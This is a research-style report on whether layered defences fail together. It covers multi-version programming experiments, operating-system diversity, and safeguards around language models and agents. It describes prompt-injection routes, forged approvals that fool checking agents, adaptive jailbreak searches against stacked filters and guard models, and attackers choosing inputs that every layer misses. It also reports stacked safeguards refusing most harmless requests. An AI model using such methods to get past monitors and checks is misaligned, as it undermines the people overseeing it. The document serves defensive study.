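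Sources can also agree on something false when nobody has manipulated them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three advanced model judges from different providers, each 91–93% accurate. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A company that treats agreement between such judges as strong confirmation therefore overestimates its evidence, and an attacker who finds an input that misleads one judge is more likely to mislead the others with it than if their errors were independent.

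### Keeping whatever gets through

An attacker can turn a small overlap between layers into a large one by sending only the actions that every layer misses. In Yang's test of checks on agents' actions, a rule layer and one model judge both missed the same 7 of 560 harmful actions, close to the number expected if their misses were independent. An attacker who could identify those seven would have no reason to send the other 553, and the joint miss rate would rise from 1.3% to 100% without any change in the layers. Yang's test included no adaptive attacker, and the paper warns against treating its result as protection from an attacker who targets the actions that both layers miss.

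How well selection works depends on what happens to the attacker when an attempt fails. If the warehouse's three layers have a joint miss rate of 0.1%, and the attacker tries attacks at random, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average. If each stopped attempt has a 1% chance of exposing the attacker and ending the campaign, the attacker has about a 9% chance of getting an attack through before being exposed. If the chance of exposure is 10% per stopped attempt, that falls to about 1%. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the layers can keep trying, without risk of exposure, until something works.

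### How failure moves between the three places

Many of these failures spread between places because a layer in one place relies on something in another. The warehouse has such dependencies in every direction.

| Starts in | Reaches | In the warehouse | Why the next layer may not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Model reasoning | An intruder edits the records that the agent reads | The judge checks plans against the same records |
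| Model reasoning | Infrastructure | A hidden instruction leads the agent to change access rights | The agent's credentials are valid |
| Physical environment | Model reasoning | Stacked boxes hide people from the scanner and the agent's camera | Both devices work, but neither has a clear view |
| Model reasoning | Physical environment | A misled agent has a robot park a pallet across a barrier's gap | The robot is following a valid command |
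| Infrastructure | Physical environment | An intruder shortens the scanners' stopping distance | The scanners work correctly with the wrong setting |
| Physical environment | Infrastructure | A visitor uses a terminal that someone left logged in | Access control recognises the account |

There is good evidence that altered data can mislead a model. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, cite a since-patched flaw in a Microsoft office assistant that let a crafted email expose private data without the user clicking anything. They argue more broadly that, because of how agents operate, small errors early in their work can grow into harmful actions later.

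Liu and colleagues argue that models also make infrastructure attacks reach further. A false message on a robot's internal network might once have misled only one controller. Software may now turn the same message into text and give it to a model as trusted evidence, and the model can use it in many decisions.

Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describes hypothetical scenarios in which failure spreads the other way, from a misled model back into infrastructure. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to contracts and payments, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker gains the agent's privileges by compromising a minor tool it uses. The payments go out under a valid identity, and the logs look normal. In another, an insider asks an agent to install a security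 patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, and deletes records that another layer would need to detect an attack.

Whether an attack on infrastructure can disable an interlock depends on how engineers build the interlock. If a door switch cuts a machine's power through its own wiring, an intruder on the network has no setting to change. But if a networked controller controls the power cutoff, the interlock works only when that controller works correctly.

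### Agents that check each other

Companies increasingly use agents to review the work of other agents, which appears to add a second layer of defence. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes how one attack could defeat both layers, which it calls correlated compromise. An attacker designs a message so that one agent takes a harmful action and the agent that should check it approves the result. The attacker needs only one point of entry, because the message spreads from one agent to others that trust it.

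They also give a simple model of the spread. If an agent trusts k compromised agents, and p₁ to pₖ are the chances that it fails to reject a harmful message from each, then

chance of compromise = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

If three compromised agents each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%. This figure holds only if the three attempts are independent, which is doubtful. If the receiving agent would respond to the same message the same way whoever sent it, the chance stays at 20%. Correlation works against the attacker here, because the extra senders add nothing. Sharma and colleagues propose tests for such attacks but report no measured rates.

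Sidot (2026), in *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, measured a similar failure in a chain of five agents that turned outside requests into running software. Three of the agents acted as checks, and the five used different models from three providers. An outsider requested a feature that would leak secret data and falsely claimed that the company had already approved it. The scanning agent passed about 80% of the resulting code, and checking agents cited the false approval in their notes. The false claim influenced checks built on different models, so using several providers did not prevent the shared failure.

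Even so, harmful software went live in only 4 of 40 runs. When Sidot removed the scanning agent, the figure rose to 18 of 40. Blocking a fifth of the code would not alone explain such a large difference. Sidot suggests that the scanner also helped indirectly, because the agent that wrote the code cleaned it up after a warning. A layer that misses most attacks can therefore still be valuable. However, the study covers only one scenario, with 20 runs in most conditions, and comes from Senthex, which makes a firewall for language models.

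Safin and colleagues also tested a forged approval hidden in a document. This time, the reviewer approved none of the unsafe tasks, but the forgery made it so cautious that it also blocked 49% of the legitimate ones. When the researchers added a filter that removed false claims of approval before the reviewer read them, the reviewer blocked only 7% of legitimate tasks but approved 4% of unsafe ones. The researchers think the filter had removed the sign of tampering that made the reviewer cautious. The policy check still stopped every unsafe action, but the result shows that a layer can weaken the next one even when it works as intended.

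Some attacks require control of several agents at once. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) found that one such attack, which corrupts the agents' consensus, succeeded 79–83% of the time. Success depended more on the type of attack than on the underlying model, which suggests that replacing the model would not have solved the problem. The test system did not cryptographically verify who sent each message or enforce a minimum number of genuine votes, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an attacker could take over enough agents in a system with those protections.

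The joint guidance from the five countries warns that a compromised agent can exploit consensus between agents, yet it recommends approval by several agents for moderate-risk actions and adds human approval for high-risk ones. The warning and the recommendation are compatible if the agents have separate credentials and sources of information. If the agents all read the same message and rely on the same records, more approvals add little protection.

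### What a second surface adds, and what it costs

An attacker limited to improving an attack on one surface would eventually reach a layer that the attack can't affect. Better wording in a delivery note may get past the judge, but not the scanner. To defeat the scanner, the attacker needs a way to change its settings through the note, or a second point of entry on the warehouse floor.

Separate surfaces can also make the attacker's search much shorter. If a single input has to get past three independent layers that each miss 10% of attempts, the attacker needs 1,000 tries on average. If the attacker can instead reach each layer through its own surface, tell when an attempt has worked, and save the result, each layer takes about ten tries, or thirty in all. The total is lower because the attacker can change the attack on one layer, such as the judge, without undoing what already works against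 another, such as access control.

These gains require access to every surface involved. Higgins, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber-Physical Risk Assessment for False Data Injection Attacks Considering Moving Target Defences*, point out that earlier work on power grids considered only whether an attacker could change a measurement, not the intrusion that has to come first. Their assessment includes the cost of breaking in through meters, the field units that collect readings, or both. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid* (2024), an attacker who wants to hide damage by replaying old readings generally has to compromise many meters.

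The attack also requires skill and careful timing. To hide a disconnected line, the attacker in the model by Lakshminarayana and colleagues must know the line's electrical properties and the state of the grid after the disconnection. *Preventing Outages under Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attack with Secured PMUs* (2022) adds that the attacker must falsify the reported status of the circuit breakers. For one form of the attack, *Localization of Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Grids Using Moving Target Defense* (2022) notes that the attacker must calculate the new power flows before disconnecting the line. Lakshminarayana and colleagues base their defence on this need for accurate knowledge. The operator changes the electrical properties of some lines from time to time, so that false data built on old information no longer matches the grid and the detector can catch it.

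Each additional surface is also another place where someone may notice the attack. Suppose the warehouse has a 20% chance of discovering a changed schedule in time, and the same chance of discovering a blocked camera. If the discoveries are independent, an attacker who does both faces a 36% risk. Blocking the camera only adds risk unless the warehouse checks the schedule against the camera. If that check nearly always catches a false schedule while the camera works, the attacker is better off doing both.

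The cross-check still forces the attacker to work on two surfaces and make the manipulations overlap. It loses this advantage if the schedule and the camera images both pass through one server, because an attacker who controls that server can change both with one intrusion, without going near the warehouse.

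## What has cyber-security research found about diverse defences failing together?

Much of what researchers know about correlated failure comes from experiments on programs rather than on defences. In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. A version that gives a wrong answer is like a layer that misses an attack, and the method works best when the versions rarely fail on the same inputs.

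The reliability of three program versions that vote and of three layers of defence depends on how often failures coincide, though the vote fails when two versions fail together and the layers fail only when all three do. Programs are far easier to test than defences because a researcher can run a million inputs and know the right answer to each.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They used different tests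 for each program so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. The researchers' test statistic implies that if the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including 704 on which at least three failed and two on which eight failed. The common faults that the researchers examined all involved programs from both universities, so the overlap did not come from one university's teaching.

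Pairs of programs differed widely in how many failures they shared, so a buyer could not have used the tenfold excess across all 27 programs to predict which pairs would fail together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs and one Irvine program on 936. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3, but the Irvine program failed on all 323 of the inputs that the Virginia program failed on. It would have been useless as a backup for that program. Another Irvine program failed on 260 inputs and shared none of those failures with any Virginia program.

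About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, but programs that shared a mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. The mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one fail on the same input only eight times. In another case, more than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. One of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail.

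Voting still greatly reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, a later paper by Knight and Leveson, gives an average failure rate of 700 per million for a single program and 40 per million for a vote of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed about once per million, so correlation made it fail about 40 times as often.

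### The objections

The experiment annoyed advocates of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. The reply quotes them at length but presents the dispute from one side.

Their main complaint was that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In their own study at UCLA, six programs in six languages had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had tested whether the UCLA programs failed independently, and that counting identical faults did not test this. In their own experiment, faults in unrelated parts of two programs had often caused failures on the same input.

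The UCLA figures are also weak evidence that testing removes unique faults more readily than shared ones. Tests after acceptance found five more faults, two of them identical, but the comparison rests on only one identical pair in each group. The original paper suggested this pattern, on the grounds that test writers share the programmers' misconceptions. If the same holds for security products, a vendor's testing against familiar attacks would improve each product but leave the misses that products have in common.

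The critics also objected that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the program was small and that students had written it. Knight and Leveson replied that the programmers had already done their own testing, that the UCLA program was also small by industrial standards, and that the rival experiments had also used students. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and theirs was six, but they argued that the extra pages dictated algorithms and so made the programs more alike.

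Joseph objected that a vote gives a wrong answer only if a majority of versions make similar errors, so versions that fail in different ways may just produce no majority. Knight and Leveson held that a system with no answer has also failed. Joseph's objection is weaker for layered defences. A layer either stops an attack or lets it through, so two layers that miss the same attack have made the same error.

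The best answer to the critics was a replication by a NASA group that David Eckhardt led and that included Kelly. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes how the group tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. The replication showed that independence can't be taken for granted, but it left open whether professional programmers or a stricter process would reduce the correlation. Knight and Leveson said only that this would have to be tested, and they limited their own conclusion to the program they had studied.

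### The same experiment with AI programmers

The students logged nearly 50 hours each on their programs. AI coding agents can now write such a program cheaply, and a researcher can vary the model, the software around it and the programming language.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original radar specification to 69 combinations drawn from five agent systems, 23 models and three languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs, and 27 of those 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

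One bad program distorts the ratio of 3.7, making it look much milder than the original ratio of ten. This program failed on 10,469 inputs, and about three quarters of the predicted coincidences come from multiplying its failures by the other programs' failures. The gap was far wider within a single language. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 coincidences, compared with about 3 expected under independence.

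Using different suppliers did not prevent programs from failing together. The 21 programs with any failures form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of the 121, the programs came from different agent systems. Most of the failures involved two of the specification's fifteen conditions, where many agents made the same mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

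Ron and colleagues then tried majority voting with every possible trio of programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a trio, which they take as strong evidence that the method is useful. But about four fifths of that fall came from outvoting the bad program, which failed on at least 10,040 inputs where no other program did. Voting could not correct the geometric mistake when two of the three programs had made it, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

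A broader study asked whether this was peculiar to the radar problem. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected solutions to 224 programming-contest problems from twelve models, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then compared the remaining ones in pairs. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, independence predicts that they share

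FᵢFⱼ / T

failures on average. Two programs that each fail 3 of 10 tests should share 0.9 of a failure, and if they share all three, the overlap is three standard deviations above the prediction. The average pair was 2.04 standard deviations above it. On a typical problem, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than independence would explain.

The average rose to 3.39 standard deviations on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. This rise seems to matter for security, since attackers look for unusual inputs. But the edge-case lists were about twice as long, and the score grows with the number of tests even when the correlation stays the same. Both averages convert to a correlation ρ of very roughly 0.7 to 0.8, so the evidence that edge cases are worse is weaker than the difference in scores makes it look.

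The most useful figure in the study is the share of the possible benefit that voting delivered. Nogueira and colleagues calculate it by dividing the reliability that voting added by the reliability it would have added if the failures had been independent.

| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 43% | 44% |
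| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| All with the same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Changing the model therefore helped much more than changing the prompt. The choice of models also mattered. The pair with the least correlated failures achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. Even so, no combination was more reliable than the best single model. The strongest pair scored 0.97, while one of its members scored 0.98 alone. An organisation that can afford either a better layer or a second one faces the same comparison. However, a second layer that can only add blocks, unlike a vote, cannot let through an attack that the first layer would have stopped.

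The researchers also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. An attacker who understood this fault could probably have made an input that defeated most of them, even though the programs would have looked diverse to a tester who saw only the failure patterns.

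The study's numbers can be generalised only to a limited extent, because the researchers excluded problems that nearly every program solved or failed, and excluded the largest models because of cost. In their data, stronger models had more distinctive failures. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites work by Goel and colleagues that found the opposite trend, with models' errors becoming more correlated as capability rises. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and it isn't yet clear which trend newer models will follow.

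### Which results apply when the cause is an attacker

No input in these experiments was chosen to make a program fail. Littlewood and Strigini asked which lessons from such work still apply when someone is trying to cause the failure.

Security specialists had objected that probability doesn't apply to attacks because they are deliberate. Engineers once made a similar objection about software because its faults are "systematic", meaning that a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time. Littlewood and Strigini reply that "deliberate" and "systematic" describe how a failure comes about, and that it is still uncertain when the next one will occur. The owner of a system doesn't know what attackers will try, and the attackers don't fully know the system. For one-off events, such as an attack by a hostile government, the probability has to express a degree of belief because there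 is no long record of past events to count.

On this view, the warning against simply multiplying failure rates also applies to security. So do comparisons between designs, which are useful because good estimates of attack rates are rare. An engineer may be able to show that one arrangement is better than another across a wide range of assumptions without knowing which assumption is right.

Simple duplication works less well than diversity. Two identical power supplies seldom burn out at the same time, so a spare is useful. But an attacker who can get into one server can usually get into an identical one, which Littlewood and Strigini describe as the main objection to relying on redundancy for security. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Spare servers still help against an attack that disables servers one at a time, but they make it easier to steal a file, because each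 copy is another place to steal it from. Secret sharing, which splits information so that no single server holds all of it, is meant to provide the benefit of several servers without this added risk.

Attacks also differ from chance failures in their timing. A program that fails once a year by chance will probably go on failing about once a year, but intruders who find a hole may use it intensively until somebody closes it. Littlewood and Strigini therefore suggest measuring the time to the first successful intrusion and treating what follows as a separate process. Suppose the warehouse's defences hold for a year, and then an intruder finds a way through all of them and uses it ten times a day. If the company needs two weeks to notice and repair the hole, it suffers 140 successful attacks. Halving the repair time prevents 70 of them. The joint miss rate affects how long the defences hold,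 but it has little effect on how quickly the company notices a breach.

The paper also describes three approaches to designing diverse defences, from least to most ambitious. The first is to keep two defences apart, with separate teams and separate power supplies, which at best makes their failures independent. The second is to force differences, for example by requiring a different algorithm for each, so that whatever the two still have in common affects them differently. The third is to find out what each defence is bad at and choose the next one to cover those weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini think defence in depth demands this third approach, with each layer "especially strong" against the threats most likely to get past the others. They cite experiments in which different methods of finding software faults did better together than they would have if their failures had been independent.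 By that standard, the warehouse company should choose its scanner more for how it performs on the plans that the judge wrongly approves than for its average performance.

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, extend this work by modelling the effort an attacker needs and the risks of the supply chain. Using two suppliers makes it less likely that a single tampered component will compromise the whole system, but it also means an attacker could corrupt either company.

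### Flaws that operating systems share

In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) used 18 years of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database to count the flaws that appeared in more than one of 11 operating systems. They were studying systems that run copies of one service on several computers and keep working when an intruder controls a few of them. If every copy runs on the same operating system, one flaw can let an intruder into all of them.

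The number was low for several combinations, and they conclude that choosing operating systems carefully can prevent shared flaws or greatly reduce them. They also warn that the database cannot support definitive conclusions. This is still the most encouraging result so far, perhaps because separate companies built many of these systems over decades, whereas the students and the coding agents all worked from one specification.

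However, the joint miss rate depends on how often attackers use each shared flaw, as well as on how many there are. Suppose that two operating systems have 100 known flaws each and share two. If attackers used all the flaws equally, 2% of the attacks on one system would also work on the other. If half of the attacks used the two shared flaws, the figure would be 50%. The same thing happened on a small scale with the student programs, where mistakes that looked equally common led to very different numbers of joint failures. The records also omit flaws that nobody has reported, including any that an attacker is keeping secret.

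Machines with different operating systems can still fail together. An application sold for several systems often has the same flaw on each, although an attacker may need different code to exploit it. If two machines accept the same password, an attacker who steals it can get into both without new code.

### The monoculture argument

The same reasoning applies to whole economies. When most organisations depend on the same software, a flaw in it exposes most of them at once. Daniel Geer and colleagues made this argument about operating systems in 2003, and Ghanem notes that others have since made it about machine-learning models.

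Suppose that 100 firms all use one operating system, and that each year there is a 10% chance of an attack that disables every computer running it. On average 10 firms are hit per year, but in any given year the number is either 0 or 100. If the firms are instead split equally among four operating systems, each with its own independent 10% chance of such an attack, the average is still 10. But the chance that all 100 firms are hit in the same year falls from 10% to 0.01%, while the chance that at least some are hit rises from 10% to 34%.

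Diversity across firms makes a general collapse much less likely and partial collapses more frequent, but it doesn't make attacks rarer for the average firm. This trade-off is good for a country that needs some hospitals to stay open. A single hospital, however, faces a 10% risk either way, so it has little reason to pay for an unfamiliar system.

The case is weaker still for mixing systems inside one firm. If a firm spreads its computers over the four operating systems, the chance that an attack hits at least some of them is 34%. The firm is better off if it can keep working with three quarters of its computers, but worse off if an intruder needs only one computer to reach the payroll. Different software helps when an attacker must defeat all of it, as with layers placed one behind another, and hurts when defeating any one piece is enough. The firm also has to patch and understand four systems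 with the same staff, so each may be less well defended than the single one was, which would raise its chance of being hit above 10%.

AI adds a kind of monoculture in which separate organisations can rely on the same models. Ghanem considers a future in which one family of models writes software, defends it and tests it for weaknesses. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, asks for checkers who are technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers, but two companies could meet all three conditions and still license the same model. Ghanem proposes measuring independence directly, by dividing the share of the builder's flaws that a checker misses by the share of flaws from elsewhere that it misses. If a checker misses 30% of the builder's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, and tests using only the other flaws would understate its miss rate on the builder's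 flaws by a factor of three. Nobody has yet measured this for building, defending and testing together, and Ghanem calls the claim that all three would fail together a hypothesis.

### Correlation inside one firm and across many

Insurers have to distinguish two kinds of correlation. Correlation within a firm determines how often its defences fail together, and so how often it makes a claim, while correlation across firms determines how many claims arrive at once.

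An insurer that covers the 100 firms above, each with a 10% chance of a claim per year, expects an average of 10 claims a year whether or not the claims are independent. If they are independent, it will get more than 20 in fewer than one year in a thousand, so it is fairly safe holding enough money for about 20. If all the firms depend on the same software and fail together, it will get 100 claims in one year out of ten. It must then hold five times as much money or exclude such events from the policy, and either choice makes insurance less attractive to the firms.

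Good layering inside each firm doesn't necessarily prevent many firms from failing together. Suppose every firm buys the same two security products, whose failures are independent of each other. The pair protects each firm well, but an attack that gets past both products at one firm will probably get past them at all the others. Conversely, if each firm buys all its layers from a single vendor, but the firms use many different vendors, a single fault can disable every defence at one firm without affecting the rest of the market.

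A firm gains when its own layers of defence fail separately, and may be willing to pay for that. It has less reason to differ from its competitors unless its insurer offers a lower premium for doing so, because the benefit goes mostly to the insurer and to everyone who depends on the industry. Mandatory security standards can work against differences between firms, since they make each firm safer partly by making firms more alike.

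### Where the measurements are thin

Nearly all of these studies use inputs that don't change in response to the defences. The radar tests used a pattern of inputs that Boeing engineers considered realistic, and nobody searched for inputs that would defeat several programs at once. The vulnerability counts don't record how attackers chose among the flaws. The correlations therefore describe ordinary use or the history of vulnerability discovery, not what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

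The failure rates of very good defences are also hard to measure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments. If two layers each miss 1 attack in 10,000, they would both miss 1 in 100 million if their failures were independent. Confirming that rate with 99% confidence would take about 460 million attacks in a row without a joint miss. An organisation that claims such a rate has almost certainly calculated it by multiplying the layers' individual miss rates.

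Each study also used components of one kind. Every radar program received the same data and had to produce the same 241 results, so a researcher could compare the failures input by input. The warehouse's layers have no common input. Access control receives a credential, the judge receives a plan, and the scanner detects an object on the floor. To find their joint miss rate, a tester would have to treat a whole intrusion as one trial and follow it from the first login to the robot's movement, which is slow and expensive even for a few hundred trials.

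None of the experiments includes a physical layer. The NASA report points out that redundancy succeeded in hardware because parts wear out independently, and that no similar conclusion follows for design faults. A safety scanner can fail either way. Its lens may get dirty at random, independently of the judge's mistakes, or its designers and the judge's may both have assumed that nobody would stack boxes in front of it. Maintenance records will eventually show how often lenses get dirty, but they will not reveal the shared assumption until somebody stacks boxes in front of the scanner.

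## Do the safeguards around language models and agents fail independently?

The layers around a language model are easier to compare than the warehouse's, because most of them handle the same text. A tester can send one prompt to a filter, a guard model and the protected model, and record which of them it gets past. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, security researchers routinely recommend stacking such layers but had never measured whether any two of them fail on different inputs.

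Their own study does this for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. They put seven layers around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that is fairly easy to jailbreak. They then repeated the work with Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size and age that refuses far more often. The layers were:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks prompts containing text that the protected model finds improbable
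- an anomaly check, which scores how odd a prompt looks on the surface and uses no model
- a guard model
- two probes, which are simple classifiers that read the protected model's internal activity, one early in its processing and one midway
- a priming prompt, which prepares the model to refuse
- a perturbation layer, which runs the model on several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the majority

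For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers ran an automated search, three times from different starting points, for a wording that would get past a given layer and draw out a harmful answer. They designed each search around the layer it had to beat, so the results describe an adaptive attacker.

### Three measures of joint failure

As explained earlier, correlating the results of separate attacks doesn't give the joint miss rate, because the attacker writes a different prompt for each layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore distinguish three quantities:

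- how far the layers are vulnerable on the same requests, when the attacker can write a new prompt for each layer
- how far the layers miss the same prompts
- how often an attacker beats the assembled stack, with every layer in place at once

An organisation that runs a stack mainly needs to know how often an attacker can beat the whole of it.

Overlap in the requests that get past two layers doesn't predict overlap in the prompts that do, and neither predicts how often an attack on both layers will succeed. Suppose an attacker can get the same 60 of 100 requests past a likelihood filter and, separately, past a guard model. The prompts that beat the filter may all be plainly worded requests that the guard model would recognise, while those that beat the guard model may all contain odd strings that the filter would catch. In that case, no prompt found so far gets past both layers. An attacker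 who now targets both together may find prompts that look natural and innocent for all 60 requests, a few of them, or none.

### Why the same requests get through

Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of layers ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 when each layer faced its own attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the search three times against Vicuna with no layers, and those runs correlated with one another at 0.620 on average. The highest correlation between layers was only 0.026 above that average, a small difference compared with the spread of the control (0.564 to 0.658). Attacks on two different layers therefore succeeded on the same requests about as consistently as two attacks on an unprotected model, so the correlations alone don't show that the layers share weaknesses.

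The layers tend to fail together mainly because the model complies with some harmful requests more readily than others, whatever defences surround it. When the researchers adjusted for how often each request succeeded against unprotected Vicuna, the average correlation between layers fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A different statistical method attributed 83% of the correlation to differences in difficulty between requests. Eckhardt and Lee predicted the same effect for programs, with inputs in place of harmful requests. The size of the effect depends on the model, however. On Llama-2, difficulty explained only 34% of the correlation, and the control runs varied too much (0.171 to 0.504) to give a usable baseline.

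The cause of the overlap affects what a company can do about it. If the overlap came from a particular pairing of layers, replacing one layer would reduce it. Nothing in these results suggests that swapping one of the six weaker layers for another of the six would help.

The guard model may not be an exception, even though its correlations with the other layers were all about 0.11 or lower. Attacks got past the guard model 3% of the time and past the likelihood filter 72% of the time. The highest correlation those rates allow is about 0.11, which is what the two layers reached. Nearly every request that got past the guard model also got past the filter, so the low correlation doesn't show that the two have different weaknesses.

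### One strong layer and four idle ones

To find out whether the layers miss the same prompts, the researchers gave every layer the same 800 prompts, all of them products of the earlier searches. The guard model blocked 786. The middle probe blocked 30, the anomaly check blocked 7, and the likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none. (The priming prompt and the perturbation layer don't block prompts. They change how the model answers.)

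The filter and the early probe never acted, so they always failed together and their correlation was exactly 1. Each was also perfectly correlated with having no layer. Without that comparison, a tester might wrongly conclude that the two mechanisms share a specific weakness.

The likelihood filter and the middle probe blocked none of the 100 prompts that the adaptive search had written for Vicuna, but they can work against other attacks. The filter blocked every prompt from an older kind of attack that adds the same string to each request, and the middle probe blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in plain wording. The researchers had set the thresholds to block about 1% of ordinary instructions. Stricter settings might have caught more attacks, with more false alarms.

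A high block rate can be just as misleading. With Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), but this made almost no difference to how often the attacks succeeded, because the model would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway. A company that used the block rate to measure how much protection the probe added would overestimate it.

### Beating the assembled stack

The search succeeded in 2.3% of attempts on Vicuna against all seven layers and 3.0% against the guard model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The guard model blocked so many attacks that any contribution from the other six layers was hard to detect, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a stack without it.

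That six-layer stack failed in 57.3% of attempts. The unprotected model failed in about 74%, and the best single layer, the perturbation layer, failed in 64.7%. Multiplying the six layers' separate failure rates gives about 14%, which is too low partly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. A more careful estimate is the share of requests that got past every layer in the separate tests, which accounts for the measured overlap between the layers' failures. That share was 47.3%, still ten percentage points too low. The same method also gave too low an estimate for all four pairs of layers that the researchers attacked as stacks, and no pair was harder to beat than its stronger layer alone.

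Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but chance failures in the searches may explain much of it. A search sometimes fails on a request where another run would have succeeded, and the estimate counts a request only if every separate search succeeded. Two runs against unprotected Vicuna, each succeeding 74% of the time with a correlation of 0.620, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. For three of the four pairs, the estimates were 65% to 67%, about what two attacks on an undefended model would give. Whichever explanation is right, testing the layers separately made the stack look stronger than it was.

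Interactions between layers are easier to see in the stack's responses to harmless requests, because no search was involved. Of 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, unprotected Vicuna refused 8 and the seven-layer stack refused 83. Those 83 include 23 that no layer refused when tested alone. The priming prompt and the perturbation layer change what the model generates, and in combination with the other layers they produced these additional refusals.

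The study covers only single prompts sent to two small models that are now several years old, so it is unclear how far its figures apply to larger models, longer conversations or prompt injection.

### Rules and judges that check an agent's actions

Yang studied layers that check what an agent is about to do, such as running a shell command or changing a database. Yang tested five layers on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the other four were model judges, three of them from one vendor. Unlike in the jailbreak study, every layer received the same inputs and there was no adaptive attacker.

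A judge could also refer an action to a human reviewer. Yang's strict count treats a referral as a miss, because nothing has yet stopped the action, while a more lenient count treats it as a catch. Under the strict count, two judges amounted to 1.22 to 1.44 multiplication-equivalent layers, and the rule layer with one judge amounted to 1.86 to 2.09. The typical correlation was 0.43 between judges and 0.01 between the rule layer and a judge.

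Under the lenient count, two judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if they failed independently. Only 1.3% got past both the rule layer and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

Yang compares the judges' correlations with a range of 0.30 to 0.75 for jailbreak safeguards. That range appears to come from an earlier version of a study by Alotaibi and Ahmed. In the current version, they give 0.49 to 0.65 for the pairs without the guard model, and they report correcting a flaw that could make attacks on different layers repeat the same search. Even with the newer figures, the comparison is doubtful, because Yang's correlations are for misses on identical actions, while the jailbreak range is for requests that got through in different wordings.

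#### No detected overlap is not independence

A correlation near zero does not show that the rule layer and the judges fail independently, because a small test can miss an overlap. Yang therefore set a standard for independence before calculating the result. When one layer missed an action, the odds that the other missed it too had to be between half and double the odds when the first layer caught it. No rule-and-judge pair met this standard after Yang adjusted for testing four of them. For one pair, the data were compatible with a change in the odds anywhere from about a third to ten times.

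All four rule-and-judge pairs met a looser standard, but Yang rejected that standard because two judges that clearly failed together also met it.

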